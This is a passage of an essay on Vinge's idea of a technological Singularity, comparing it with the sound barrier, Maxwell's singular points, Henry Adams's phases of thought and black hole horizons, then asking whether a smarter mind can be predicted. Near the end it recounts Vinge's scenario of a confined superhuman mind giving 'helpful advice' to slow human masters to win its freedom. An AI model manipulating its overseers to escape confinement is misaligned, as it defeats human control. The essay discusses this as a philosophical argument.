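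## Singularities that mark a change of regime

When an equation gives an infinite value for a measurable quantity, physicists usually conclude that it leaves something out. The omission makes almost no difference at first but eventually matters a great deal, and past that point the system follows rules that are not in the equation. Vinge explained his use of "singularity" this way in 1998, in reply to commentators in Hanson's debate. He had borrowed the word from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, where it marks a point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and a "more complicated description" is needed. He did not claim that anything would become infinite, and he thought the name's greatest weakness was probably that it implied this.

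A singularity that marks a change of regime does not necessarily hide what lies beyond it. Whether people on one side can learn about the other side depends on why the simple model fails.

### The sound barrier

One comparison in Vinge's 1993 paper suits this reading better than his black hole. Ideas were spreading ever faster, he wrote, and "the Singularity moves closer as we accelerate", like the shock in a compressible flow. (A flow is compressible when the density of the air changes noticeably, as it does near the speed of sound.) Just after an aircraft passes the speed of sound, a shock wave forms ahead of its nose, and the wave moves nearer as the aircraft speeds up. The comparison is a little odd if taken literally, because the aircraft pushes this shock ahead of it and never flies through it. But aircraft do fly through the speed at which a well-known formula for lift has a singularity.

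An aircraft's Mach number, M, is its speed divided by the speed of sound. At low speeds, engineers can treat the density of air as constant. At higher speeds, they correct for changes in density by multiplying the lift by 1/√(1 − M²), which is the Prandtl–Glauert rule. The factor is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 1.67 at Mach 0.8 and about 7 at Mach 0.99. At Mach 1 it is infinite, and above that it contains the square root of a negative number. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Linearized Subsonic Flow*, calls infinite lift "an impossible result" and says the rule is accurate only up to about Mach 0.8.

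The infinity comes from a simplification. A thin wing at a slight angle changes the speed of the air around it by only a small fraction, u, so the derivation of the rule ignores u in one place and keeps only 1 − M². *Derivation of the Small Disturbance Potential Flow Equation*, a set of teaching notes from Georgia Tech, keeps u, and the quantity becomes 1 − M² − 2.4M²u, where 2.4 is a constant for air. Suppose that u is 2%. At Mach 0.5, 1 − M² is 0.75 and the extra term is only 0.012, so ignoring it makes little difference. At Mach 0.99, 1 − M² is only 0.02 and the extra term is 0.047, more than twice as large, so it can no longer be ignored.

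The total is then negative, so the air at that spot is moving faster than sound although the aircraft is not. A pressure disturbance spreads in every direction in slower air, including upstream, but air moving faster than sound carries it downstream. The extra term also makes the equation nonlinear, so effects are no longer proportional to their causes, and the solutions can include shock waves, very thin layers in which pressure and temperature jump. Well above Mach 1, 1 − M² is large and negative, and engineers can ignore u again. The lift there is proportional to 1/√(M² − 1), which also goes to infinity as M falls to 1. Both simple formulas fail at Mach 1, but the more complicated equation gives finite answers near it.

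Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* describes the first flight through this gap, on 14 October 1947. Engineers had no wind tunnel data on flight beyond Mach 0.85. As the rocket-powered Bell X-1 passed Mach 0.87, a pocket of supersonic air formed over its wing, ending in a shock wave. Pilot Chuck Yeager's Mach meter moved smoothly through 0.98 and 0.99 to 1.02, paused, and jumped to 1.06. The flight was smooth, although some engineers had feared violent buffeting and a loss of control.

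By then the theory of supersonic flow was decades old. William Rankine worked out the equations for air crossing a shock wave in 1870, and in 1887 Ernst Mach published a photograph of the shock waves around a bullet. Ludwig Prandtl and Theodor Meyer extended the theory to slanting shocks in 1908, five years after the Wright brothers first flew. Rankine's equations rely on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, so they can be used without knowing what happens inside the shock. If air meets a head-on shock at Mach 2, for example, its pressure rises 4.5-fold. An approximation had failed while the theory behind it still held, but the engineer Theodore von Kármán remembered that around 1941 aircraft designers "thought the troubles indicated a failure in aerodynamic theory".

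The designers' troubles were still real. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that an aircraft's drag coefficient is higher near the speed of sound than beyond it, because shocks form erratically there, and falls once the flow is fully supersonic. Lift could also fall where the rule predicts a rise. Anderson reproduces measurements from 1920 in which the lift coefficient of one wing section dropped sharply at 350 miles an hour, less than half the speed of sound. The infinity correctly marked the speed of sound as important but did not reliably predict what would happen. Similarly, someone who extrapolates an economic curve to a date of infinite output could be right that something will change around then but wrong about even the direction of the change.

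### Maxwell's singular points

Near Mach 1, prediction failed because engineers extrapolated a formula too far. Prediction can also fail when the model is correct, if the outcome depends on causes too small to measure. Maxwell's "singular points" are examples of this. In *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, delivered in Cambridge in February 1873, he called a state stable if an infinitely small change in it now makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change may make a finite difference within a finite time. People never know the present exactly, so they cannot predict what an unstable system will do. Besides the balanced rock, his examples include a spark that sets fire to a forest and a spore that blights all the potatoes.

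Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If the error in the rock's predicted position grows tenfold every second, measuring its position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only three seconds.

Maxwell also compared such moments to standing on a watershed, where a deviation too slight to notice decides which of two valleys a person will go down into. Nobody can tell which valley it will be, but a surveyor can map both beforehand, and the laws of motion are the same on the ridge as on the slopes. In this case, people can study the state beyond the singular point as well as they can study anything else.

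He added that singular points are isolated and take up no appreciable part of life. People can therefore often use statistics to predict human conduct, especially in crowds, and can often predict what a person of settled character will do. But he also thought that the higher a being's rank, the more singular points it has. If so, minds greater than ours would be harder to predict in detail, though not necessarily in the aggregate.

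Maxwell believed that all great human achievements depend on using unstable moments, and Vinge drew a similar conclusion in 1993. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," he wrote. He thought that competition would bring about the Singularity if it was possible, but that people could still set the initial conditions and make a less harmful version more likely. He admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. Choosing one requires some idea of its effects, so his advice makes sense only if people can partly foresee what follows the Singularity.

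### Henry Adams and the phases of thought

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), an essay in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, the American historian Henry Adams treated human thought as a substance that passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam. He borrowed the idea from the physicist Willard Gibbs, though he acknowledged that Gibbs had meant something else by "phase". Chemists use pressure, temperature and volume to find the critical point at which one phase changes into another. Adams replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration, and kept volume.

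In Adams's scheme, a religious phase lasted until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes began a mechanical phase that ended in 1900. An electric phase would follow, then an ethereal one, named after the ether that physicists supposed filled space. Adams assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the phase before, and that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. The religious phase therefore took 90,000 years and the mechanical phase 300. The electric phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917, and the ethereal phase about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

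The results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Counted in centuries, the electric phase would last 1.7 centuries, until about 2073. The rule also does not produce a final date by itself. After the phase of four years come phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and every later phase is still longer than one year, so the series could go on forever. Thought reaches its limit in 1921 only because Adams had no more phases on his list. He described the exercise as guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, notes that some critics have thought the book was not meant seriously.

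The comparison with water is more useful than the dates. Water expands by about 4% as it warms from 20°C to 99°C, then boils and takes up about 1,600 times as much room. Someone who extended the earlier trend would have expected it to expand only very slightly more over the next few degrees. The molecules are unchanged, but they no longer hold together as they did, and this new collective behaviour does not show in the trend for the liquid.

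Adams imagined an ape facing the same difficulty a hundred thousand years ago. Looking back over the history of life, the ape might well have expected further progress, but in the old directions, such as swimming like a fish or soaring like a bird. It "could have felt no conscious wish to become a mathematician." The ape lacked the idea of what was coming, though it had measured nothing wrongly. Vinge made the same point 84 years later when he compared people with animals.

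Each change of phase in Adams's history happened only once, so a historian has just a few dissimilar cases from which to predict the next one, whereas people studying steam can boil water whenever they like. Adams nevertheless suggested two possible outcomes. Thought might settle into a very long stationary period, as John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with consequences as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

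He also tried a comparison with the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun for centuries, swung round it in a few hours and flew back the way it had come. He gave it up because the comet gained speed too slowly to match the forces at society's disposal, which by his estimate had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. The comet would also be a poor model of an unforeseeable break, because Newton's laws predict the sharp turn as well as the long fall.

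### A critical date near 2050

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) used ideas from physicists' mathematical theory of phase changes to study history. They fitted curves similar to the 1960 population formula to two thousand years of data on world population and output, and to stock market indices, including a Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. The simplest fits gave a critical date of 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow. They then added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, each about 36% as long as the one before. They had found the same pattern in materials about to break and in markets before crashes. The best fits with oscillations gave 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. After repeating the population fit with some data points added or removed, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

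This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The oscillations add three adjustable numbers to a short list of population figures, so a closer fit was to be expected. A second solution for population gave 2079, far outside the ten-year margin. Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the candidate fits for the Dow because some of the numbers were outside the ranges they considered reasonable. Their curve also had the Dow reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow did not close above 36,000 until November 2021 or above 40,000 until May 2024, and it began 2026 below 50,000.

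Johansen and Sornette wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and that friction and the limited size of real systems smooth them out. Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but air drag and contact with the table stop a real coin first. They therefore did not see the slowdown in population growth as a problem, but as a sign that the transition had begun. By their figures, growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the critical date, a gap of only 4% of the period they studied.

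Their hypothesis is hard to test because they counted the slowdown in its favour, and continued acceleration would have supported it too. The demographic transition would also produce the same population figures even if nothing else changed.

Their curve contains no information about the new regime, so they drew their scenarios from debates about population and the environment. These include a severe recession, rich communities living behind fortifications, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, which might start a new acceleration towards another singularity centuries later.

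### Whether the far side is unknowable

Engineers could study supersonic flow before anyone flew in it because they had equations more fundamental than the rule that failed, and because bullets already travelled that fast. Nobody has a more fundamental equation of history that the growth curves approximate, and nobody has watched another civilisation go through the change. In practice, people might know very little about a new regime before it arrived, because they lacked a theory and examples. They could learn more if they found either, whereas calling the future unknowable implies that neither would help.

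Vinge's 1998 definition does not go that far, since someone might write the "more complicated description". He remarked that the commentators had criticized his claim about unknowability more often than anything else. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He called a milder version "very credible", in which progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality from past progress and less knowable.

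Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" kept many intelligent people from thinking seriously past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was gradual.

A change of regime is a good reason to expect the future to be less knowable, because old trends stop being a guide, but it doesn't imply that people cannot find new guides. The claim that the future is unforeseeable needs a barrier to information, such as the event horizon in Vinge's original comparison with a black hole.

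## The comparison with black holes

In 1983, Vinge compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole. Most later writers compare it to the event horizon instead. This changes the claim, because the horizon only prevents information from getting out, whereas at the centre general relativity, physicists' best theory of space and time, can no longer be used to predict what happens.

### An edge that nobody feels

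A rocket needs a speed of √(2GM/r) to coast away for ever from a body of mass M, starting at a distance r from its centre, where G is the gravitational constant. That speed equals the speed of light, c, when r = 2GM/c², which is about 3 km for the mass of the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) gives a radius of a little under a centimetre for the Earth, and notes that John Michell thought of bodies whose escape speed reaches that of light in 1784, using only Newton's physics. A rocket could still climb out of one of Michell's dark stars by keeping its engine running, but in general relativity the sphere of radius 2GM/c² is an event horizon, and a rocket inside it cannot get out because nothing outruns light.

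Physicists long mistook this sphere for a singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 solution of Einstein's equations measures the separation of nearby events by

ds² = −(1 − R/r)c²dt² + dr²/(1 − R/r) + …

where R is the horizon radius and the dots stand for sideways movement. At r = R the second term divides by zero. Landsman (2022), in *Penrose’s 1965 singularity theorem*, recounts that Arthur Eddington called the sphere a "magic circle" and that Einstein still described it as singular in 1939. Georges Lemaître had shown in 1933 that the singularity was fictitious, but few people noticed. In 1958 David Finkelstein used coordinates in which nothing becomes infinite there, and recognised the sphere as a one-way membrane. The infinity had come from the way of labelling points. Lines of longitude have a similar problem at the North Pole, where they all meet although the ice is perfectly ordinary.

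Some infinities in forecasts may be of this kind. In the *AI 2027* forecast, one measure becomes infinite when AI can match people on tasks of any length. A plot of the share of tasks on which AI matches people would instead show the same event as a curve reaching 100%.

A traveller feels less stretching at the horizon of a larger black hole. Gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head, and at the horizon this difference is inversely proportional to the square of the hole's mass. The table gives figures for non-rotating holes and a person two metres tall, where 1 g is the strength of gravity on Earth.

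| Mass of the hole | Radius of the horizon | Extra pull on the feet at the horizon | Longest time left after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sun | 3 km | 2 billion g | 15 microseconds |
| 4 million Suns (like the one at the centre of our galaxy) | 12 million km | 0.0001 g | 62 seconds |
| 5 billion Suns | 15 billion km | under a billionth of a g | 21 hours |

A small black hole would tear an astronaut apart before she reached its horizon. At a large one, she would notice nothing as she crossed, and no instrument could detect the crossing, because the position of the horizon depends on what happens later. Suppose that a thin shell of light, with the energy of four million Suns, is closing in on another astronaut from every side. Nothing can outrun the light to warn her, and the shell exerts no gravity in the space inside it. Once the shell is 24 million km away, she is inside an event horizon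 and cannot escape, even though the space around her is still empty and flat. If she sends out a flash at that moment, it meets the shell 12 million km from her, exactly at the horizon radius, and gets no further.

Similarly, no measurement on the day can confirm an announcement that history has crossed its event horizon. The announcement is a forecast, because whether a date was a point of no return depends on what people do afterwards and on what they could have done.

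### A moment in the future

Most people picture the singularity as a place in the middle of a black hole that a traveller could avoid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The event horizon’s involved, but the singularity is committed* that he used to imagine a traveller floating about freely for a while before reaching it.

The signs in Schwarzschild's formula show why she cannot. The term with the minus sign marks the direction of time. Outside the horizon, this is the term in t. Inside, R/r is greater than 1, so the signs of the t and r terms flip and r plays the role of time. Moving towards smaller r is then like getting older. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, avoiding the singularity would mean not moving forward in time.

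She can still affect how long she has. Lewis and Kwan (2007), in *No Way Back*, calculated the time between horizon and singularity for travellers with rockets. The longest possible time is πGM/c³, or about 15 microseconds for each solar mass. A traveller in free fall gets all of it only if she starts from rest at the horizon. One who fell from far away gets 4GM/3c³, which is about 26 seconds in the hole of four million solar masses. If she accelerates outwards for the right length of time and then coasts, she can come close to the maximum of 62 seconds, but accelerating for too long loses time again.

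Some textbooks advise a traveller falling into a black hole to relax and leave her engine off, on the grounds that free fall takes longer than any other path between two events. *Prolonging The Inevitable* (2024) calls this the "stop squirming" fallacy. The rule compares paths with the same start and end, but the singularity consists of many events, and a traveller who uses her engine can reach it at a different event.

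This feature suits history rather well, because the Singularity is supposed to be a time, and nobody can avoid reaching next year. But for a non-rotating black hole, the theory contains no moments after the singularity, so there are none for the horizon to hide. Vinge's Singularity ends the human era and another era follows, so the question of what the world will be like afterwards has no counterpart in this kind of black hole.

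### What Penrose proved

Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem on singularities proves that some paths through space-time come to an end. Popular accounts usually make the stronger claim that a singularity is a point of infinite density.

Romero (2026) sets out the proof step by step in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*. The proof starts from a trapped surface, a closed surface in gravity so strong that even the light leaving it outwards converges. Let x be the fraction by which a narrow bundle of this light shrinks in cross-section per unit of distance. Penrose assumed that gravity never spreads light out, which holds for ordinary matter. Then x grows at a rate of at least x²/2. This is the hyperbolic law that von Foerster and his colleagues applied to population, so x becomes infinite within a distance of 2/x₀, where x₀ is its starting value.

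That infinity is harmless, because it means only that neighbouring rays cross, as sunlight does at the focus of a magnifying glass. But if every ray lasted long enough to reach a crossing, the region that light from the surface can reach would have a closed boundary of finite size. Such a boundary cannot exist in the kind of space-time Penrose assumed, where space is infinite and its state at one moment determines its state at all other times. So at least one ray must end before it reaches a crossing.

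This argument does not require the density or the curvature of space-time to become infinite. Both do in Schwarzschild's solution and the simplest models of collapsing stars, but a path can also end where neither does. If someone cuts a hole in a flat sheet of paper, every line that used to cross the hole stops at its edge, but the paper is still flat. Landsman points out that the theorem leaves this possibility open and contains nothing about event horizons. It therefore does not prove that black holes form, although the Nobel committee's citation gives that impression.

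Penrose knew about the gap, and in 1969 he tried to fill it with a conjecture called cosmic censorship. In its weak form, it holds that when real matter collapses, a horizon always hides the singularity. Without a horizon, the singularity would be "naked", and physicists could not rule out anything emerging from it. The philosopher John Earman gave the examples of lost socks and televisions showing an old Nixon speech. Critics have found counterexamples to several versions of the conjecture, and nobody has proved a satisfactory version.

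Romero thinks it is a mistake to talk of things coming out of singularities. In his view, a singularity is a feature of a model, not an object in the world, so it cannot emit anything. He calls Penrose's result an incompleteness theorem because it uses general relativity to show that some of the theory's own models are incomplete.

Vinge's argument is very similar in this respect. He extrapolated the progress of technology and concluded that it would lead to minds that made such extrapolation worthless, so his method also implied its own failure. His last step is weaker than Penrose's, because Penrose deduced his conclusion from stated assumptions, while Vinge described the unknowability of superhuman minds as a "claim (conjecture)".

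Cosmic censorship has no obvious counterpart in history. A horizon would protect the rest of the universe from whatever goes wrong at a singularity, but anyone who lives through the Singularity will be exposed to its effects.

### From the centre to the edge

In his 1983 column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes at length, Vinge called the coming transition "impenetrable" and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding." These are different problems, since something hidden from view can still be ordinary enough to understand. The centre of a black hole presents both, because the horizon hides it and general relativity fails there.

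By 1998, Vinge had kept only one part of the comparison, the failure of the theory. This reading is close to Romero's view of real singularities. It also makes the black hole unnecessary, because the lift formula that fails at the speed of sound would illustrate the same point just as well.

Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999), a short essay for the Long Now Foundation, kept the comparison with a black hole and drew on more of its details. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity, which lies at the centre of a black hole. A few paragraphs later, he writes that people treat events "beyond the imagined event horizon" as unknowable, which moves the breakdown to the black hole's edge.

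Brand was more concerned with how the metaphor affects people. If the world a few decades from now is unknowable, nobody has much reason to plan for it. People then come to value speed, and actions that once looked reckless seem decisive. He also compared the strain of rapid change to the stretching of a traveller who falls into a black hole, and feared a "dismemberment" of society in which some people follow technology over the horizon while others lag behind.

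Kurzweil deliberately bases his comparison on the black hole's horizon. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he denies that anything in history will become infinite, and estimates that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. He holds that quantum mechanics rules out infinite values in physical singularities too, so in both fields the word refers to unimaginably large ones. Physicists, he says, are mainly concerned with the horizon around the singularity, which is hard to see past. He estimates that a human brain can perform at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and concludes that people today will find it just as hard to imagine the thoughts of a civilisation that performs 10⁶⁰ per second in 2099.

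In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) repeated that seeing past the horizon is "difficult rather than impossible". Part of his explanation is wrong. He attributed the difficulty to very large densities at the horizon, but a horizon can pass through empty space, and large black holes need not be dense. A hole with the mass of five billion Suns is less dense than air, if its density is calculated as its mass divided by the volume of an ordinary sphere of the same radius.

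Kurzweil also hoped that some information might leak out in Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes should give off according to quantum theory. Hawking had recently conceded that this might happen. But the radiation would be useless in practice for seeing inside a black hole. The glow from the one at the centre of our galaxy has a temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees above absolute zero, and a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take around 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate.

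His account also does not give the historical horizon a definite position. He says that when the early internet doubled from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but that doubling from 10 million changed society. These effects came on gradually, whereas a black hole's horizon is a sharp boundary.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, placed humanity inside the event horizon in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He nevertheless forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026, that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Near the end he wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". A traveller inside a black hole could not see the path ahead, because no light from further in reaches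 her.

Altman also wrote that "from a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit". In relativity, a traveller crossing a black hole's horizon sees her own watch run normally, while a distant observer sees her slow down, redden and fade without ever seeing her cross. Altman's point resembles the traveller's experience, since he thinks the change will feel manageable to the people living through it. But he seems to mean only that progress looks different depending on where you are on the curve. He says it always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is "one smooth curve". This is true of any exponential curve and has nothing to do with relativity.

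If Altman's comparison is taken literally, a gentle crossing of the horizon is no reassurance. When someone falls from far away into a non-rotating black hole, the extra pull on her feet rises to 10 g only about a tenth of a second before she reaches the singularity, whatever the hole's mass. In the hole of four million solar masses, she would be comfortable for nearly all of the 26 seconds between the horizon and the singularity.

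### Missing news and missing theory

If a horizon is just a boundary that messages cannot cross, then every future date is already behind one, whether or not anyone ever builds a thinking machine, because no signal travels from the future to the past. People can still make forecasts by reasoning from what they know now, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses centuries ahead. The claim about the Singularity must therefore be that this reasoning will fail.

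General relativity still makes predictions beyond an event horizon, because its equations describe both sides and nothing in them changes at the boundary. Lewis and Kwan could use them to work out how many seconds a traveller inside has left, and how she should use her engine, without a single observation from inside. The equations might still be wrong about real black holes. In the comments on Aaronson's post, the mathematician Greg Kuperberg suggests that general relativity probably does fail at horizons in a sense that depends on the observer, since otherwise there would be no Hawking radiation. Physicists outside a horizon have a detailed theory of what lies just behind it, but no observations, because nobody who went in to check could report back.

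Kurzweil relied on this when he wrote that we can "use our intelligence to infer what life is like inside". The physics supports him, but only because physicists have equations they trust on both sides of the event horizon. To make the same inference about history, he would need a theory that covers superhuman civilisations as well as human ones. His main evidence is a set of growth curves, and extending a curve into new conditions is much less reliable than applying Einstein's equations.

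At the singularity, physicists lack a theory that works. General relativity cannot explain what finally happens to matter in a black hole, even with more data or cleverer calculation. A historical break of this sort would leave people knowing much less, and Vinge's image of an opaque wall depends on it. But it would not make the future permanently unknowable. Romero insists that questions about the interior are not unanswerable in themselves, though they cannot be answered within general relativity. Physicists are looking for a quantum theory of gravity that would answer them.

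Einstein's equations give a rotating black hole a second boundary inside the event horizon, called a Cauchy horizon, which does limit prediction itself. Someone who knew the exact state of the universe at one moment, and could apply the equations perfectly, could work out everything up to the Cauchy horizon. Beyond it, the equations allow more than one continuation. Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture implies that prediction cannot fail in this way under realistic conditions, because small disturbances would destroy the boundary. The question is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports results suggesting that some versions of the conjecture are false.

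If the Singularity were a Cauchy horizon in history, a person who knew every fact about 2025 and every law of nature still could not work out what happened after it. Vinge did not need a claim this strong, because he was writing about human forecasters with human models, who might fail where a better-informed or more intelligent reasoner would succeed.

### No way back, and nobody outside

A horizon is also a point of no return, but this limits what a traveller can control rather than what she can foresee. If she has just fallen into a large black hole, she can still see the stars behind her and calculate how long she has left, but she can do very little about it. Someone walking in thick fog has the opposite problem, since he cannot see where he is going but can turn round.

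Nothing can return from inside a black hole's horizon, because nothing can travel faster than light. In history the obstacles to turning back would be ones such as expense and rivalry between countries, which people sometimes overcome. Brand assumed in 1999 that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it" if people gave warning early. Altman thinks the takeoff has begun, yet he urges the world to solve the problem of aligning AI with human wishes and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In his view people can no longer avoid superintelligence but can still decide much of what it leads to. By contrast, every path inside a non-rotating black hole leads to the singularity, and a traveller with an engine can change only how soon they reach it.

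History has no equivalent of the distant observer. Kuperberg argues that every event horizon depends on an observer, because it marks the region from which you cannot get back to that observer. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan replied that a black hole's horizon deserves special status, since everyone who hovers at a fixed distance from the hole shares it. But he agreed that it does not separate people who all fall in. If two friends dive in together, one can cross first and then fire a rocket to slow down, so that the other can catch up inside.

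People who live through the same years are more like those two friends than like an astronaut and a distant astronomer, because nobody stays behind in 2025 to watch the others disappear. No physicist can go into a black hole and bring back a report, but people can check a prediction about 2045 by waiting until then.

Brand's divided society comes closest to having an outside observer, because the people who lag behind would watch the others vanish. But those ahead could still send messages back, and the people left behind could receive them even if they didn't understand them.

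Some horizons depend on how the observer moves. Egan describes a rocket that accelerates steadily through empty space at a rate a. Light that starts more than a distance c²/a behind it never catches up, so the pilot has an event horizon even though there is no black hole. At 1 g the horizon is about one light year away, and it disappears if she switches off the engine.

Alexander Chislenko proposed something similar for history in the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry, and a position that keeps moving. He thought society's development had already become unpredictable to most people, so for them the Singularity had arrived. The horizon at sea also depends on the observer and recedes as they approach it. It is about 5 km away for someone standing on a beach and about 36 km away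 for someone on a cliff 100 metres high.

Chislenko's version explains why an expert and a bystander can disagree about how much of the future is foreseeable. It also fits Moravec's 1982 reply to Vinge that those who took part in the transition would find it intelligible. But if each person's horizon recedes as they learn more, the Singularity is no longer a single event that happens on a particular date.

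A moving horizon could still get closer to the present. Suppose that people can see ahead only through a certain amount of change, as much as the world went through between 2000 and 2020. If change came twice as fast, that amount would take ten years, and if it came twenty times as fast, one year. If change kept speeding up exponentially, the horizon would keep getting closer to the present but never reach it. This would be a serious loss for anyone trying to plan, even though foresight would never end suddenly.

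### Other names

People who take the idea seriously have often disliked the word. Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, thought it useful to jolt people out of expecting straight-line progress. He wanted them to expect an S-shaped curve, in which change speeds up and later slows down. But the mathematical associations of "singularity" led the more apocalyptic among them to expect a sudden jump, so he suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge liked "the transcendence" but worried about its religious associations.

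Others suggested different names. Damien Broderick called his 1997 book *The Spike*, after the shape of the curve. Max More, also in the 1998 debate, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because superhuman minds would still have to deal with slower people and institutions. Some made fun of the word. A 1994 piece from the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, treats excited talk about the Singularity as the symptom of an illness.

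Physicists and philosophers have a similar argument about their own term, though "singularity" is still in use in both fields. Some prefer the term "singular spacetimes", because "a singularity" sounds like an object with a location, and there are no locations where the geometry has broken down.

Each proposed replacement keeps only part of what Vinge meant. "Spike" and "Surge" describe the speed of change, "Concept Horizon" the limits of foresight, and "transcendence" the arrival of greater minds. If greater minds are the essence of the idea, as Vinge held, the case for unpredictability has to depend on what people can work out about a mind more intelligent than their own.

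## Whether a smarter mind can be predicted

Vinge never set out his case for unpredictability as a formal argument. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. After the Singularity, minds much smarter than human ones will direct the course of events.
2. To predict what a mind will do, you have to think at least as well as it does.
3. People cannot think as well as those minds.
4. So people cannot predict what those minds will do, and therefore cannot predict the course of events.

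The third premise follows from what "smarter" means. The first is open to doubt, since accidents and physical limits also shape events, and people can sometimes forecast what a whole society will do without forecasting what anyone in it will do. But most of the dispute is about the second premise. Yudkowsky gave the usual reason for accepting it when he described the event horizon school, which is that you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

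### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge supported the second premise by comparing minds of different kinds. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

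He called this advantage weak superhumanity, meaning a mind like a human one that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would require a better kind of mind. He found it hard to say what that would be like, so he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At the prisoner's speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, and the dog would presumably gain experience but still think like a dog. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

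Only strong superhumanity gives the second premise much support. A person could have any thought that a merely faster mind has, so people could follow its reasoning if it waited for them to catch up. If it didn't wait, they would have too little time to predict it, because one day of its thinking would take them about 2,700 years to work through. More time might not help them predict a strongly superhuman mind, just as it doesn't help the dog.

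Vinge also wrote, however, that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. He guessed that such minds could communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. If some guesses about that world are better than others, people can know at least a little about it.

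### A proof by contradiction

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offered what looks like a proof of the second premise. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

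The proof rules out only a less intelligent person predicting every decision a superintelligence makes. Someone who foresees only some of the decisions can copy only those, and she may do much worse than the superintelligence on the rest, so there is no contradiction. Suppose a chess player has a 90% chance of guessing each move of a stronger program. In a 40-move game, she will probably guess most of its moves, but her chance of guessing all of them is only about 1.5%, and the ones she misses may well be the ones that beat her.

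Yampolskiy defines unpredictability only as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" a system's specific actions, and he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose details nobody can work out without going through every step, and found that some are predictable on a coarser scale. He concludes that nobody can make AI completely safe, but that people can make it safer because they can predict some of what it will do. The second premise has to be much stronger than Yampolskiy's claim, since Vinge's opaque wall hides the general features of the future as well as the details.

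The proof also assumes that predicting a mind's decisions requires matching its ability. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI, limits the claim to people who predict without a machine's help and to tasks too complicated for perfect play. Anyone with a second copy of a chess program can usually predict its next move by running the copy. A reader's comment below the article suggests that a person could also do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce each second of its computation. Running a copy is more practical, but the mind has to be built before anyone can copy it, so a forecaster who lives before the Singularity cannot use this method.

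A mind doesn't have to be superior to be unpredictable in detail. According to Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), a program that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess ratings show how far someone can predict a result without predicting the moves. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

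E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

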